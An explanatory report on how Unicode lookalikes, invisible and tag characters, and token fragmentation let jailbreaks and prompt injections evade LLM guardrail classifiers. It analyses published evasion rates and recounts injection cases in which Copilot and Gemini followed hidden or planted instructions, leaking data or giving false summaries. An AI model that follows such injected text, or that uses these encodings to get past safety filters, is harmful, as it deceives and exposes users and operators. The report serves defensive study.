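# Unicode and Token-Splitting Prompts That Evade LLM Guardrails: The Public Evidence and Its Use in Steering Studies

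## What is a character-variant prompt, and what has to read it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Companies that deploy these models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, and many also add a guardrail, a system that inspects the model's input or output and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. A guardrail can be as crude as a list of forbidden words, but more often it is a classifier, typically a much smaller language model, trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe.

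A character variant is a version of a prompt whose characters differ from the original but whose meaning can still be recovered. If someone writes "lower" with a Russian о in place of the Latin o, a person sees the usual word and a large model can often work out what it means, but a classifier trained on ordinary spelling may not recognize it. This matters when the prompt is a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get an answer that the model's safety training forbids) or a prompt injection (text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend). Most of the public evidence that guardrails miss such prompts comes from researchers' demonstrations and security companies, not from attacks on real users.

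### The route of a prompt

In a simple deployment, a prompt goes through these stages:

1. It arrives as a sequence of code points, the numbers that Unicode, the international character standard, assigns to characters.
2. The operator may normalise it, which means rewriting the text so that equivalent characters get one standard form. This step is optional.
3. The guardrail's tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one, that a model receives as a single symbol). The guardrail's classifier turns the tokens into a score, and the system blocks the prompt if the score passes a threshold.
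4. If the prompt gets through, the LLM's own tokeniser cuts the text up again, usually with a different vocabulary.
5. The LLM starts its answer and either complies or refuses. A second guardrail may check the answer before the user gets it.

The guardrail and the model therefore split the same string into different token sequences, and the choice of tokeniser is one cause of missed detections. The operator also has to choose which copy of the prompt to normalise. If only the guardrail gets the normalised copy, the model answers a text that the guardrail has not checked.

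### Characters, shapes and numbers

UTF-8 is the most common way of storing Unicode text. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a study of how unusual characters affect linguists' text collections, compares it to a look-up dictionary. A string of bits leads to a code point, the code point to an abstract character, and the character to a glyph, the shape that a font draws on the screen. The capital A has the code point U+0041 (the part after the plus sign is a hexadecimal number) and takes one byte of storage. The pound sign takes two bytes and the euro sign three. The mathematical double-struck A, U+1D538, takes four, and software treats it as a different character from the ordinary A, just as it does the euro sign.

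Several characters can share a shape because "Unicode encodes characters, not glyphs," as the *Security Issues FAQ* from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, puts it. The Consortium gives the example of the Latin B and the Greek capital beta. They look the same in most fonts, but their lower-case forms are b and β, so a function that converts text to lower case would break if they shared a code. Cyrillic and Latin also share many letter forms for historical reasons, but have separate codes.

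Security engineers knew about these lookalikes long before LLMs, mainly from fake web addresses. The Unicode Consortium thinks people often overstate that danger, since most phishing relies on social engineering or on misleading names in ordinary letters. A lookalike address fools a person because its characters look familiar. A text guardrail receives only the numbers that encode the characters, not their shapes, so it fails to recognise a word that a person can still read.

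The variants that researchers test fall into five broad classes, shown here on a harmless word.

| Class | What changes | "lower" as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike | A homoglyph (a character that looks like another but has a different code point) replaces a letter | lоwer, with the Cyrillic о, U+043E |
| Invisible | A character with no visible shape stands between letters | lo[U+200B]wer, with a zero-width space where the brackets are |
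| Accented or full-width | Letters carry marks, or come in another width or style | lówer; ｌｏｗｅｒ |
| Respelled | Digits or wrong letters stand in for the right ones | l0wer; lowwer |
| Respaced | Spaces or punctuation break the word up | lo wer; l-o-w-e-r |

The categories overlap. Di Cristofaro counts styled letters such as the double-struck A as homoglyphs, but this table groups them with full-width letters because the same kind of normalisation removes both. An unusual character doesn't by itself show bad intent, since styled letters are common on social media and many emojis are several characters joined by an invisible one, the zero-width joiner.

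### What normalisation repairs and what it leaves

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between character sequences. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should look and behave the same, such as é as one code point and é as an e followed by a combining accent. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, because the sequences represent the same abstract character but may look different, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9.

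To normalise a string, a program first replaces each character that has a decomposition in the Unicode data with its parts, repeating until nothing decomposes further. It then sorts combining marks, such as accents, into a fixed order. Two of the four standard forms, NFD and NFKD, stop there. The other two, NFC and NFKC, then join letters and marks into single characters again where the data allow it. The K marks the forms that apply compatibility decompositions as well as canonical ones, so NFKC and NFKD decompose more characters.

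NFKC splits the single-character ligature "ﬃ" into three letters and turns the one-character Roman numeral Ⅳ into a capital I and a capital V. It also converts full-width letters to ordinary ones. The Unicode Consortium's *Halfwidth and Fullwidth Forms* (2024) gives the full-width A, U+FF21, a compatibility mapping to the ordinary A, and maps the rest of the alphabet in the same way. A guardrail that applies NFKC first therefore receives ｌｏｗｅｒ as "lower".

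NFKC keeps accents because it takes an accented letter apart and then puts it back together. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a D with a dot above keeps its dot. An operator who wants "lówer" to become "lower" has to add another rule, such as decomposing the text and deleting the marks.

Decomposition also leaves the Cyrillic о unchanged, because it changes only characters that have a decomposition mapping, and this letter has none. Codepoints' *U+043E Cyrillic Small Letter O* describes it as "not a composition". The Unicode Consortium's definitions lead to the same result, because compatibility equivalence joins forms of one abstract character, and a Latin o and a Cyrillic о are two different abstract characters. The Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a separate set of data for lookalikes. One line of that data maps the Cyrillic с to the Latin c, and the examples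 include the word "scope" beside a lookalike written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

NFKC leaves the zero-width space (U+200B) in place. The code chart in the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard 5.0* shows a mapping to the ordinary space for the thin space and the hair space, but none for the zero-width space. This result still holds because the Consortium's stability policy requires all versions from 4.1 onwards to normalise a string identically if they contain all its characters.

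None of the four normalization forms changes ASCII characters (basic unaccented letters, digits and punctuation), so they do not affect respelled and respaced words such as "l0wer" and "lo wer".

To catch the lookalikes and the invisible characters, a program can compute what the Unicode Consortium calls a skeleton. It decomposes the string canonically, deletes every character that the standard classes as "default ignorable", replaces each remaining character with a prototype from the lookalike data, and decomposes the result again. (The full version first puts right-to-left text into display order.) Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by the blogger paultendo, notes that the zero-width space is default ignorable and counts 6,565 mappings in the lookalike data. "Lower" with a Cyrillic о and "lower" with a zero-width space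 both have the same skeleton as the plain word. But the Consortium designed the procedure for comparing identifiers such as user names and domain names. It says that skeletons are not meant for display, and that some of the tests built on the data will flag many legitimate strings.

Aggressive normalisation also loses information. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Both forms turn 2⁵, written with a superscript character, into 25. The Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, "especially where there are security concerns". A prompt is general text that also raises security concerns, so this advice does not settle what a guardrail should do. Deleting invisible characters can also change a word's meaning. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* gives a Persian example in which a zero-width non-joiner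 is the only difference between a word that means "names of" and one that means "a letter".

A product may also normalise less than its users assume. Di Cristofaro tested three programs that linguists use to count words, including SketchEngine, which applies NFKC. He gave them a file of 8,160 Latin and common characters. SketchEngine skipped some that NFKC should have folded, among them two styled forms of q and one of c in the less-used Latin blocks. AntConc, another of the three, found only 2,000 different characters under its default handling and dropped the rest. These programs are not guardrails, but they are mature text tools and they handle the same characters in three different ways, so an operator who reads "Unicode normalisation" on a product sheet has good reason to test it.

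### How a tokeniser splits the word

After any normalisation, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. Most current LLMs use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes as follows. Training starts from a vocabulary of single characters. The program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary and records the join as a merge rule. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. To tokenise new text, it splits the text into characters and applies the merge rules in the order they were recorded, until no rule applies. This produces exactly one tokenisation for each string, called the canonical tokenisation.

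Suppose a very small tokeniser has learned three rules:

1. l + o → lo
2. lo + w → low
3. e + r → er

"Lower" starts as l|o|w|e|r. The first rule gives lo|w|e|r, the second low|e|r and the third low|er. The word costs two tokens.

If the second letter is a Cyrillic о (U+043E), the first rule doesn't apply, because it matches only the Latin o (U+006F). The second rule doesn't apply either, because there is no "lo" to merge. Only the third applies, and the result is l|о|w|er. Changing one character has doubled the number of tokens and removed "low", which carried most of the meaning. An accented ó or a zero has the same effect.

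If the tokeniser splits text into words at spaces before it merges, and keeps no token for the space itself, then inserting a space to make "lo wer" gives lo|w|er. The first rule still works, but "lo" and "w" are now in separate words and cannot merge. A zero-width space in the same position also separates them, but it remains as an extra token in the middle. Full-width letters block all three rules and leave five single characters, unless NFKC has run first, in which case the result is still low|er.

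Splitting a word into more or different tokens than usual is called fragmentation. A model receives each token as an entry number in its vocabulary, and it has learned a separate list of numbers for each entry. The entry for "l" doesn't record that it is the first letter of "low", and the entry for the Cyrillic о doesn't record that it looks like the Latin one. Any such connections the model has learned come from text in which similar fragments occurred. Real tokenisers have tens of thousands of rules or more, and many start from bytes instead of characters. In those, a Cyrillic о begins as two symbols, which a rule learned from Russian text will usually join.

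Guardrail classifiers often use one of two other methods. WordPiece, the tokeniser of Google's BERT models, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it gives priority to pairs that occur together more often than the frequency of their parts would suggest. It tokenises a word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what follows, and so on, regardless of the order of the merges. With "low" and "er" in the vocabulary, it too produces low|er. If any character in a word is missing from the vocabulary, though, the usual implementation replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token, so a rare lookalike can erase a word that BPE would only have broken up.

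Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and removes the tokens whose loss least worsens its fit to the training text. Each remaining token has a probability, and the tokeniser picks the split whose probabilities have the highest product. If "low" has probability 0.02, "er" 0.05, and "lo" and "w" 0.01 each, then low|er scores 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and lo|w|er scores 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005. The tokeniser picks low|er, which scores 200 times higher. If a Cyrillic о replaces the Latin o in "lower", neither "low" nor "lo" is available, so the tokeniser has to choose among less probable splits.

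A string can have many valid tokenisations under a BPE vocabulary, just as it can under Unigram. A tokenisation of a string x is any sequence of vocabulary entries v₁, v₂, …, vₘ that gives x when joined end to end. With the five letters and three merged pieces in the toy vocabulary, "low" can be written in three ways (l|o|w, lo|w, low) and "er" in two, so "lower" has six tokenisations. BPE only ever produces one of them. The number of tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the string. Geh and colleagues give an example from Meta's Llama 3, whose tokeniser always splits "penguin" into p|enguin, although peng|uin would be just as valid.

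They study what happens when a model receives one of those other splits of the same text, whereas a character variant changes the text itself. Someone typing into a chat window can't choose the split, because the tokeniser produces the canonical one. Choosing it requires passing tokens to the model directly, which anyone running an open model on their own machine can do. Character variants produce a similar effect through typed text alone, because a changed string has a different canonical split.

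### Two rates under one name

A prompt can get past the guardrail without producing a harmful answer from the model, so the two outcomes need separate measures. The evasion rate is the share of altered malicious prompts that a guardrail labels benign. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives a harmful answer. Papers use "attack success rate" for both, so the reader has to check whether the researchers counted the guardrail's labels or the model's answers.

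In an invented example, a guardrail passes 80 of 100 altered malicious prompts. The model behind it refuses 60 of those, misunderstands 15 because the text is too garbled, and gives a harmful answer to 5. The evasion rate is 80%, but the attack success rate against the whole system is only 5%. In general, the attack success rate is the evasion rate multiplied by the share of passed prompts that get a harmful answer, here 0.80 × 5/80 = 0.05. Computing that product from two separate experiments, one on a guardrail and one on a bare model, is risky because the changes that best hide a prompt from the guardrail may also make it hardest for the model to understand.

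The baseline matters too. If the same guardrail passes 30 of the 100 prompts in their original spelling, the altered characters have added 50 percentage points, not 80. Some studies avoid this problem by using only prompts that the guardrail caught in their plain form. This is acceptable if they say so, but their rates can't be compared with those of a study that starts from all prompts.

Harmful answers are harder to count than labels. Geh and colleagues, who test jailbreaks and safety-classifier evasion separately, note that automated judges often accept an answer that neither refuses nor properly answers the request. They therefore use StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies with the request and how relevant it is. An average score differs from both of the two rates, because a mean of 0.3 could come from full compliance with three requests in ten or from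 weak answers to all ten.

### Reading and changing the model from inside

The guardrails described so far work on text. Researchers can also work on a model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers inside the model at each layer and token. A word that the tokeniser splits into four pieces has four activations at each layer, while its usual spelling may have only two.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of the prompt's text. Researchers train it on examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and then use it to estimate the label of a new prompt.

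A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make refusal more likely. The model then continues with the activation h' = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength.

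## Which guardrail products have failed on character variants, and by how much?

Most of the public figures for named products come from one study. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six guardrails from Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Protect AI and Vijil. The researchers work at Lancaster University and at Mindgard, a university spin-off that sells security testing for AI systems. They placed each guardrail in front of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and rewrote 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks using twelve classes of character variant. These included lookalike, accented, respelled and respaced text, several kinds of invisible character, and upside-down letters.

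| Guardrail | What the researchers tested | Average evasion rate, injections | Average evasion rate, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | Downloadable model | 87.95% | 91.67% |
| Protect AI v1 | Downloadable model | 77.32% | 51.39% |
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | Hosted service | 71.98% | 60.15% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | Downloadable model | 70.44% | 73.08% |
| NeMo Guard (Nvidia) | Downloadable model | no figure | 72.54% |
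| Protect AI v2 | Downloadable model | 20.26% | no figure |

The researchers call these numbers attack success rates, but they are evasion rates, because they are based on the guardrails' labels in a demonstration and not on GPT-4o-mini's answers.

Evasion rates vary widely between classes, which the averages hide. *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, Mindgard's summary of the study for customers, reports that some classes got past several guardrails every time, including Protect AI v2. If v2's 20.26% is a plain average over twelve classes and one of them scored 100%, the other eleven average about 13%, so at least one scored that or less. For an attacker who can try all twelve classes, the highest rate matters more than the average, provided the model behind the guardrail can read the altered text.

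### How much the altered characters add

The jailbreak averages seem to include prompts that the guardrails miss even in ordinary spelling. Seventy-eight jailbreaks in twelve versions make 936 altered prompts, and all five averages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 936: 858 for Vijil, 684 for Prompt Guard, 679 for NeMo Guard, 563 for Prompt Shield and 481 for Protect AI v1. Only about one two-decimal percentage in eleven fits a whole count out of 936, so five fits are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers therefore seem to have kept all 78 jailbreaks in the calculation, whether or not a product caught them in plain form. (The injection averages can't settle the same question, because any percentage at all lies within a hundredth of a point of some whole count out of 5,712.)

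In an earlier test, reported in *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, Mindgard found that Prompt Shield detected 89.03% of a curated set of plain jailbreaks. If Prompt Shield also missed 10.97% of the plain jailbreaks in the later study, the altered characters account for about 49 percentage points of that study's 60.15% miss rate, which is still a large effect.

The baseline for Meta's product depends heavily on where the operator sets the threshold. The model card for the later version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, also gives results for the first Prompt Guard. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, the first version caught 21.2% of unaltered English jailbreaks in Meta's private test set. It therefore missed about 79%, which is higher than the 73.08% miss rate that Hackett and colleagues measured on altered jailbreaks. Their threshold must have been looser or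 their prompts easier to detect.

The same card gives a reason to doubt the best result in the table. Meta compared several detectors in AgentDojo, a test environment in which AI agents meet injected instructions while doing their tasks. With each detector set so that it reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, the first Prompt Guard prevented 67.6% of attacks and Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2%. Meta competes with Protect AI and doesn't say which version it ran. If it was v2, then v2 catches few plain attacks when it has to spare harmless text, and its low evasion rate may come partly from flagging a lot of harmless text too. Because a guardrail that blocked every prompt would have an evasion rate of zero, evasion rates should be reported with false-alarm rates (the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail flags).

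Hackett and colleagues used public prompt sets, which guardrail makers can train on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that other guard models were less accurate on 145 prompts written for the study than on 1,300 public benchmark prompts. If some of the six products had largely memorized the public prompts, their detection rates on plain text would be inflated, and changing a few characters would lower those rates more than it would for unfamiliar prompts. The gap between plain and altered text would then overstate the effect of character changes on new attacks, though the total evasion rate on new attacks could still be as high or higher.

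### How precise the figures are

The sample of 78 jailbreaks is small. Each prompt changes a class result by 1.3 percentage points, and a class result of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 476 injections, the margin for a result near 72% is about 4 points. Averaging over the twelve classes reduces the error less than twelve independent samples would, because each class uses the same 78 prompts and a prompt that is easy to disguise one way may be easy to disguise another way.

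This rules out ranking products whose scores are close, such as Prompt Guard and NeMo Guard, which differ by 5 prompts out of 936. Sampling error can't explain the gap between Vijil at 91.67% and Protect AI v1 at 51.39%, or the gap between Protect AI's two versions on injections. Mindgard concludes that "there is no best guardrail", which fits the jailbreak column and the perfect scores in single classes. It fits the injection column less well, because Protect AI v2's average there is 50 points below the next lowest.

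Mindgard has a commercial interest in the result. Its summary advises companies not to rely on a single classifier, to add runtime testing and to attack their own systems regularly, and Mindgard sells a platform that automates such attacks. This is a reason to seek independent replication, but not to dismiss the numbers. The paper appeared at an LLM security workshop in Vienna in August 2025, and Mindgard says it has released the original and altered prompts and the experimental outputs. Anyone with access to the downloadable models can check most of the table. Replicating the Azure row is harder because Microsoft can change the service at any time.

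### The earlier test of Microsoft's service

Mindgard's 2024 test used five classes of variant and placed two Azure guardrails in front of GPT-3.5 Turbo. One guardrail, Prompt Shield, looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The other, AI Text Moderation, scores text for hate speech, sexual material and other harmful content.

Mindgard reports that four of the five classes reduced Prompt Shield's detection by between 78.24% and 100%, and that the fifth raised it by 12.32%. These must be relative changes, since a rate that starts at 89.03% can't lose 100 points. The four classes therefore evaded detection between about 81% and 100% of the time, while the fifth raised detection from 89.03% to almost exactly 100%. Perhaps the unusual character itself triggered detection in the fifth class, in which case Prompt Shield would also flag harmless text that contains it.

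The 2024 evasion rate, averaged over the five classes, was between 68% and 76%. The 2025 average for jailbreaks was 60.15%. The later study used seven more classes, so the drop may reflect the different mix of classes rather than a fix.

The result for AI Text Moderation needs more caution. Mindgard tested the filter on 1,000 posts from a white supremacist forum, 109 labelled in the dataset as hate speech and 891 as benign, and reports 90% accuracy. If that means the share of all posts labelled correctly, it is a weak baseline, because a filter that called everything benign would score 89.1%. Mindgard also counted an evasion whenever the severity score fell below 4, so a small drop near the threshold counts as much as a complete miss. By this measure, character variants reduced detection by 83.05% to 100%. Techniques that replace or misspell the most important words reduced detection less,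 by up to 58.49% on Text Moderation and by 5.13% to 12.82% on Prompt Shield.

### What counts as a deployed guardrail

Hackett and colleagues tested six guardrail products that companies can deploy. Strictly speaking, a guardrail is deployed when it checks the traffic of a working application, and the six products differ in how close they come to that.

Microsoft runs Prompt Shield on its own servers, and the researchers, like any customer, could only send text and receive a verdict. Their results therefore include the effect of any normalisation or other cleaning Microsoft applied, which makes the Azure row good evidence about a service customers were buying. The service had been available only since 28 March 2024, when its public preview began, according to Zarfati (2024) in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, though the jailbreak half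 is an older feature under a new name. Mindgard notes that Azure's OpenAI service enabled Text Moderation automatically but required users to switch on Prompt Shield themselves.

The other five are publicly downloadable models. The researchers ran them with full access to their internals, and the rates are for the classifiers alone. An operator may add a normaliser before the classifier, change the threshold or add a second check, any of which could change the rates.

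Many operators probably do none of this because they use ready-made packages. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes LLM Guard as a "production-oriented toolkit" and runs the toolkit's injection scanner with Protect AI's v2 classifier. Mindgard puts LLM Guard's downloads at more than 225,000 in March 2025, although a download may be for a test, an automatic rebuild or coursework. Some classifiers are also available as hosted services. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* offers Meta's newer classifier at $0.04 per million tokens, so a company can rent the same model that a researcher can download to a laptop.

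Even a guardrail that fails often may be worth having. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the Azure model catalogue entry for the first version of Prompt Guard, argues that less motivated attackers fall back on common tricks that are easy to detect, and that a successful attack has to get past both the classifier and the model behind it. Character variants challenge the second argument. The two barriers give their full protection only if they fail on different prompts, and a large model may understand a garbled prompt that a small classifier can't. But the model can still refuse a prompt it understands, so the argument partly holds.

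### What the makers changed

Mindgard says it made its first disclosures in February 2024 and its last in April 2025, and that all the makers agreed to publication. In its slightly different detailed timeline for Microsoft, Mindgard found the weakness on 20 February 2024, sent a written report on Text Moderation on 4 March, and reported the weakness in Prompt Shield on 6 June. By 18 June Microsoft had rated the issue as moderate and said fixes were on the way. Mindgard says Microsoft had deployed "stronger mitigations" by October 2024, but doesn't say what they were or how well they worked.

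As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* page gives no detection rates for altered text, though it lists "Encoding Attacks", including character transformation, among the classes of attack that the service recognises. The page already had this wording in May 2024, before Mindgard reported Prompt Shield in June. Microsoft warns customers there that the service may miss some attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and that they should always add further layers of validation. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a library for running different guardrails through one interface, cites the study by Hackett and colleagues on its *Azure Prompt Shields guardrail* page and calls the service "defense-in-depth, not a complete mitigation".

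In its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, Meta now tells developers to migrate from the first Prompt Guard to the second. According to the new model card, Meta modified the tokeniser to resist fragmented tokens and inserted whitespace, the specific effects of respacing text. The card doesn't claim protection against lookalikes and gives no results on altered text. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the larger of the two new models caught 97.5% of plain jailbreaks, up from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. Meta still warns that attackers may develop methods aimed at the classifier. In an informal check soon after the release, Chester, a security engineer at SpecterOps, found that some altered prompts still passed, but he measured no rate (*Tokenization Confusion*, 2025).

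Rerunning the old jailbreaks on Prompt Guard 2 and comparing the totals would be misleading, because Meta has also changed what the classifier is meant to detect. The new version labels a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, however harmful the request. Meta dropped the first version's separate "injection" label, which it found too broad to be useful. A careless retest would therefore count a harmful request without an override as an evasion, even though the new version is designed to label it benign. A fair retest would start with prompts that the new version catches before their characters are altered.

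Protect AI's is the only product the table covers in two versions, and its figure for injections fell from 77.32% in the older version to 20.26% in the newer one under the same test. Mindgard says Nvidia, like Microsoft, acknowledged the problem.

### Newer guardrails in 2026

The explanation for these failures has changed little since 2024. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection published in October, states that detectors often classify only plain, mostly English text and that training against attacks includes few encoded or perturbed examples.

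The closest thing to a retest covers different products. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared fifteen guardrails on Russian requests before and after eight kinds of alteration. These include character replacement, inserted symbols, transliteration, text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, and milder changes such as putting everything in capitals. The test has two advantages over the one by Hackett and colleagues: it reports misses on plain and altered text side by side, and it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology, which reveals false alarms.

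| Guardrail | Harmful requests missed: plain | altered | Harmless requests flagged: plain | altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety (Nvidia) | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 (Nvidia) | 26% | 39% | 4% | 7% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

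After the changes, twelve of the fifteen guardrails missed more harmful requests, with increases of 6 to 19 percentage points. That is far less than the figure of about 49 points for Prompt Shield in 2025, but the difference doesn't show a year of progress because the tests were not alike. Most of these guardrails are much larger than the classifiers Hackett and colleagues tested, and they screen for harmful content rather than attempts to override instructions. The alterations are also gentler on average, and the researchers fixed them in advance instead of adapting them to each product.

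HiveTraceGuard-Pro is also the researchers' own product. They wrote the Russian test set, used it during development and trained their model on five of the eight alterations. No third party has reproduced the comparison. The model's low miss rate on altered text comes with more false alarms, which rise from 2% to 13%, and to 26% for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

Llama Guard 4 and two versions of Llama Guard 3 instead missed fewer harmful requests when the characters were altered. Llama Guard 4's miss rate fell from 38% to 16%, but the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 24%. It seems to have treated the odd spelling as suspicious in itself. Counting only evasions would make this look like an improvement.

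## Have invisible characters reached deployed assistants?

In the guardrail tests, researchers altered prompts to hide them from software. Invisible characters can also hide text from people, which matters once an assistant reads emails, calendar entries and web pages that strangers wrote.

### The gap between the screen and the model

A calendar program usually shows nothing for an invisible character, but an assistant's tokeniser still turns it into tokens unless the operator has removed it first. A calendar entry can therefore contain text that reaches the model but that the user can't see.

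Most invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, only separate or join their neighbours. The Unicode tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) can spell out a message, because they include an invisible counterpart of every printable ASCII character. Unicode created them to label text by language and then abandoned the idea, according to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*. A sentence written in tag characters is invisible on most screens, but a model that has learned which ASCII characters they correspond to can read it. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling. It is an extreme kind of character variant, because it replaces every character of the instruction.

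Researchers at Embrace the Red showed that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, collect sensitive data such as passwords and send it to an outsider. The attack required Copilot to read the attacker's email or document, have access to other programs such as Slack, and accept invisible text, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods*. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August 2024, according to a news report that Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) cites.

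### What FireTail tested

In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, tested six assistants with text written in tag characters. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reported that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek processed the text, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it. FireTail (2026) later tested a slightly different set of six with a related method that hides an instruction behind an ordinary emoji.

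| Assistant | Tag characters, September 2025 | Text hidden behind an emoji, published January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Processed | Processed |
| Grok | Processed | Processed on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Processed | Resisted |
| ChatGPT | Resisted | Resisted |
| Claude | Resisted | Resisted |
| Copilot | Resisted | Not in the test |
| Meta's assistant | Not in the test | Resisted |

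These are yes-or-no results, so they can't be compared with the evasion rates of guardrail products. The attack on Grok took two attempts, which suggests that a single "resisted" result may not be final. DeepSeek's better result in January doesn't show that the flaw was fixed, because the method was different.

The three failures of September differ in seriousness because the hidden text reaches each assistant by a different route. BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability* lists these routes: calendar entries and email for Gemini, posts on X for Grok, and the prompt itself for DeepSeek. An attacker can mislead a Gemini user just by sending a calendar invitation, but has to get a DeepSeek user to paste in the text.

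The calendar tests are the best documented. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, a first-hand account by vict0ni, describes an invitation whose title looked like just "Meeting". When Gemini reported the event to the recipient, it added that the meeting was optional, which the sender had written in tag characters. The testers also replaced the description, the link and the organiser's name and address. All of this worked even if the recipient hadn't accepted the invitation.

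In another test, an invisible instruction led Gemini to recommend a potentially malicious website for discounted phones, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. In all of these tests, the harm was false information in Gemini's answer. Much of the press coverage also mentions hidden commands that make Gemini search an inbox or send out contact details. FireTail presented this as something an attacker could do, but the published examples don't include a successful run.

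It is less clear how the other three assistants resisted. Infopackets credits input sanitisation, meaning that the operator removes the characters before the model receives them. Cyber Security News says only that the three "appear to scrub" them. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a filter removed the hidden text or the model received it and ignored it. The difference matters to developers who use the same model without the company's interface.

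### Google's refusal and FireTail's reply

FireTail reported its findings to Google on 18 September 2025. Google answered that the technique "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Social engineering means deceiving a person rather than breaking into a machine. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that removing a means of social engineering does make users safer. He advised organisations to consider switching off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar until Google deals with the problem.

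Google's response leaves the final check to users, and Android Authority interpreted it the same way. But users are poorly placed to spot the false details, because the calendar shows an ordinary title and the details appear in an answer from an assistant they have reason to trust. They could compare every calendar entry with the summary, but then they would have little use for the summary.

Snider's answer makes whoever passes raw text to the model responsible for filtering it. Google is responsible for Gemini in its own office software, since it runs both the calendar and the assistant. When another company builds a chatbot on Gemini, that company's developers are responsible, and BeyondMachines relays the advice that they should filter tag characters "at the very minimum". A platform can also clean text before it reaches any assistant. WordPress, the website software, seems to remove tag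 characters from the text it stores, according to the Language Log post.

Google could reasonably argue that an attacker can do much the same thing with ordinary words. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Miggo put a plain-language instruction into a calendar invitation. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a day, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and told the user only that the time slot was free. That is worse than anything in FireTail's calendar tests, and deleting invisible characters would not have prevented it. Microsoft (2025) makes the same point about its own products, noting that even a plain text file can contain a prompt injection.

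So a filter for tag characters would not make Gemini safe against prompt injection, but it would restore one check, because a suspicious recipient can read an instruction in an invitation only if it is visible. Tag characters have few legitimate uses in ordinary mail apart from the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, so a filter that spares those flags should damage little. FireTail has the better case on this narrow question, but it also has a product to sell. It built its own detection of ASCII smuggling for companies' LLM logs.

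Google's refusal is odd because it had told Gmail users in June 2025 that indirect prompt injection (the kind that arrives in emails, documents or invitations) was "demanding immediate attention and robust security measures", as quoted in Tenable's *Why Google’s Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks*. Google may think it can stop harmful actions later without cleaning the text. That would fit its reply, but blocking actions would not prevent a summary from naming the wrong organiser.

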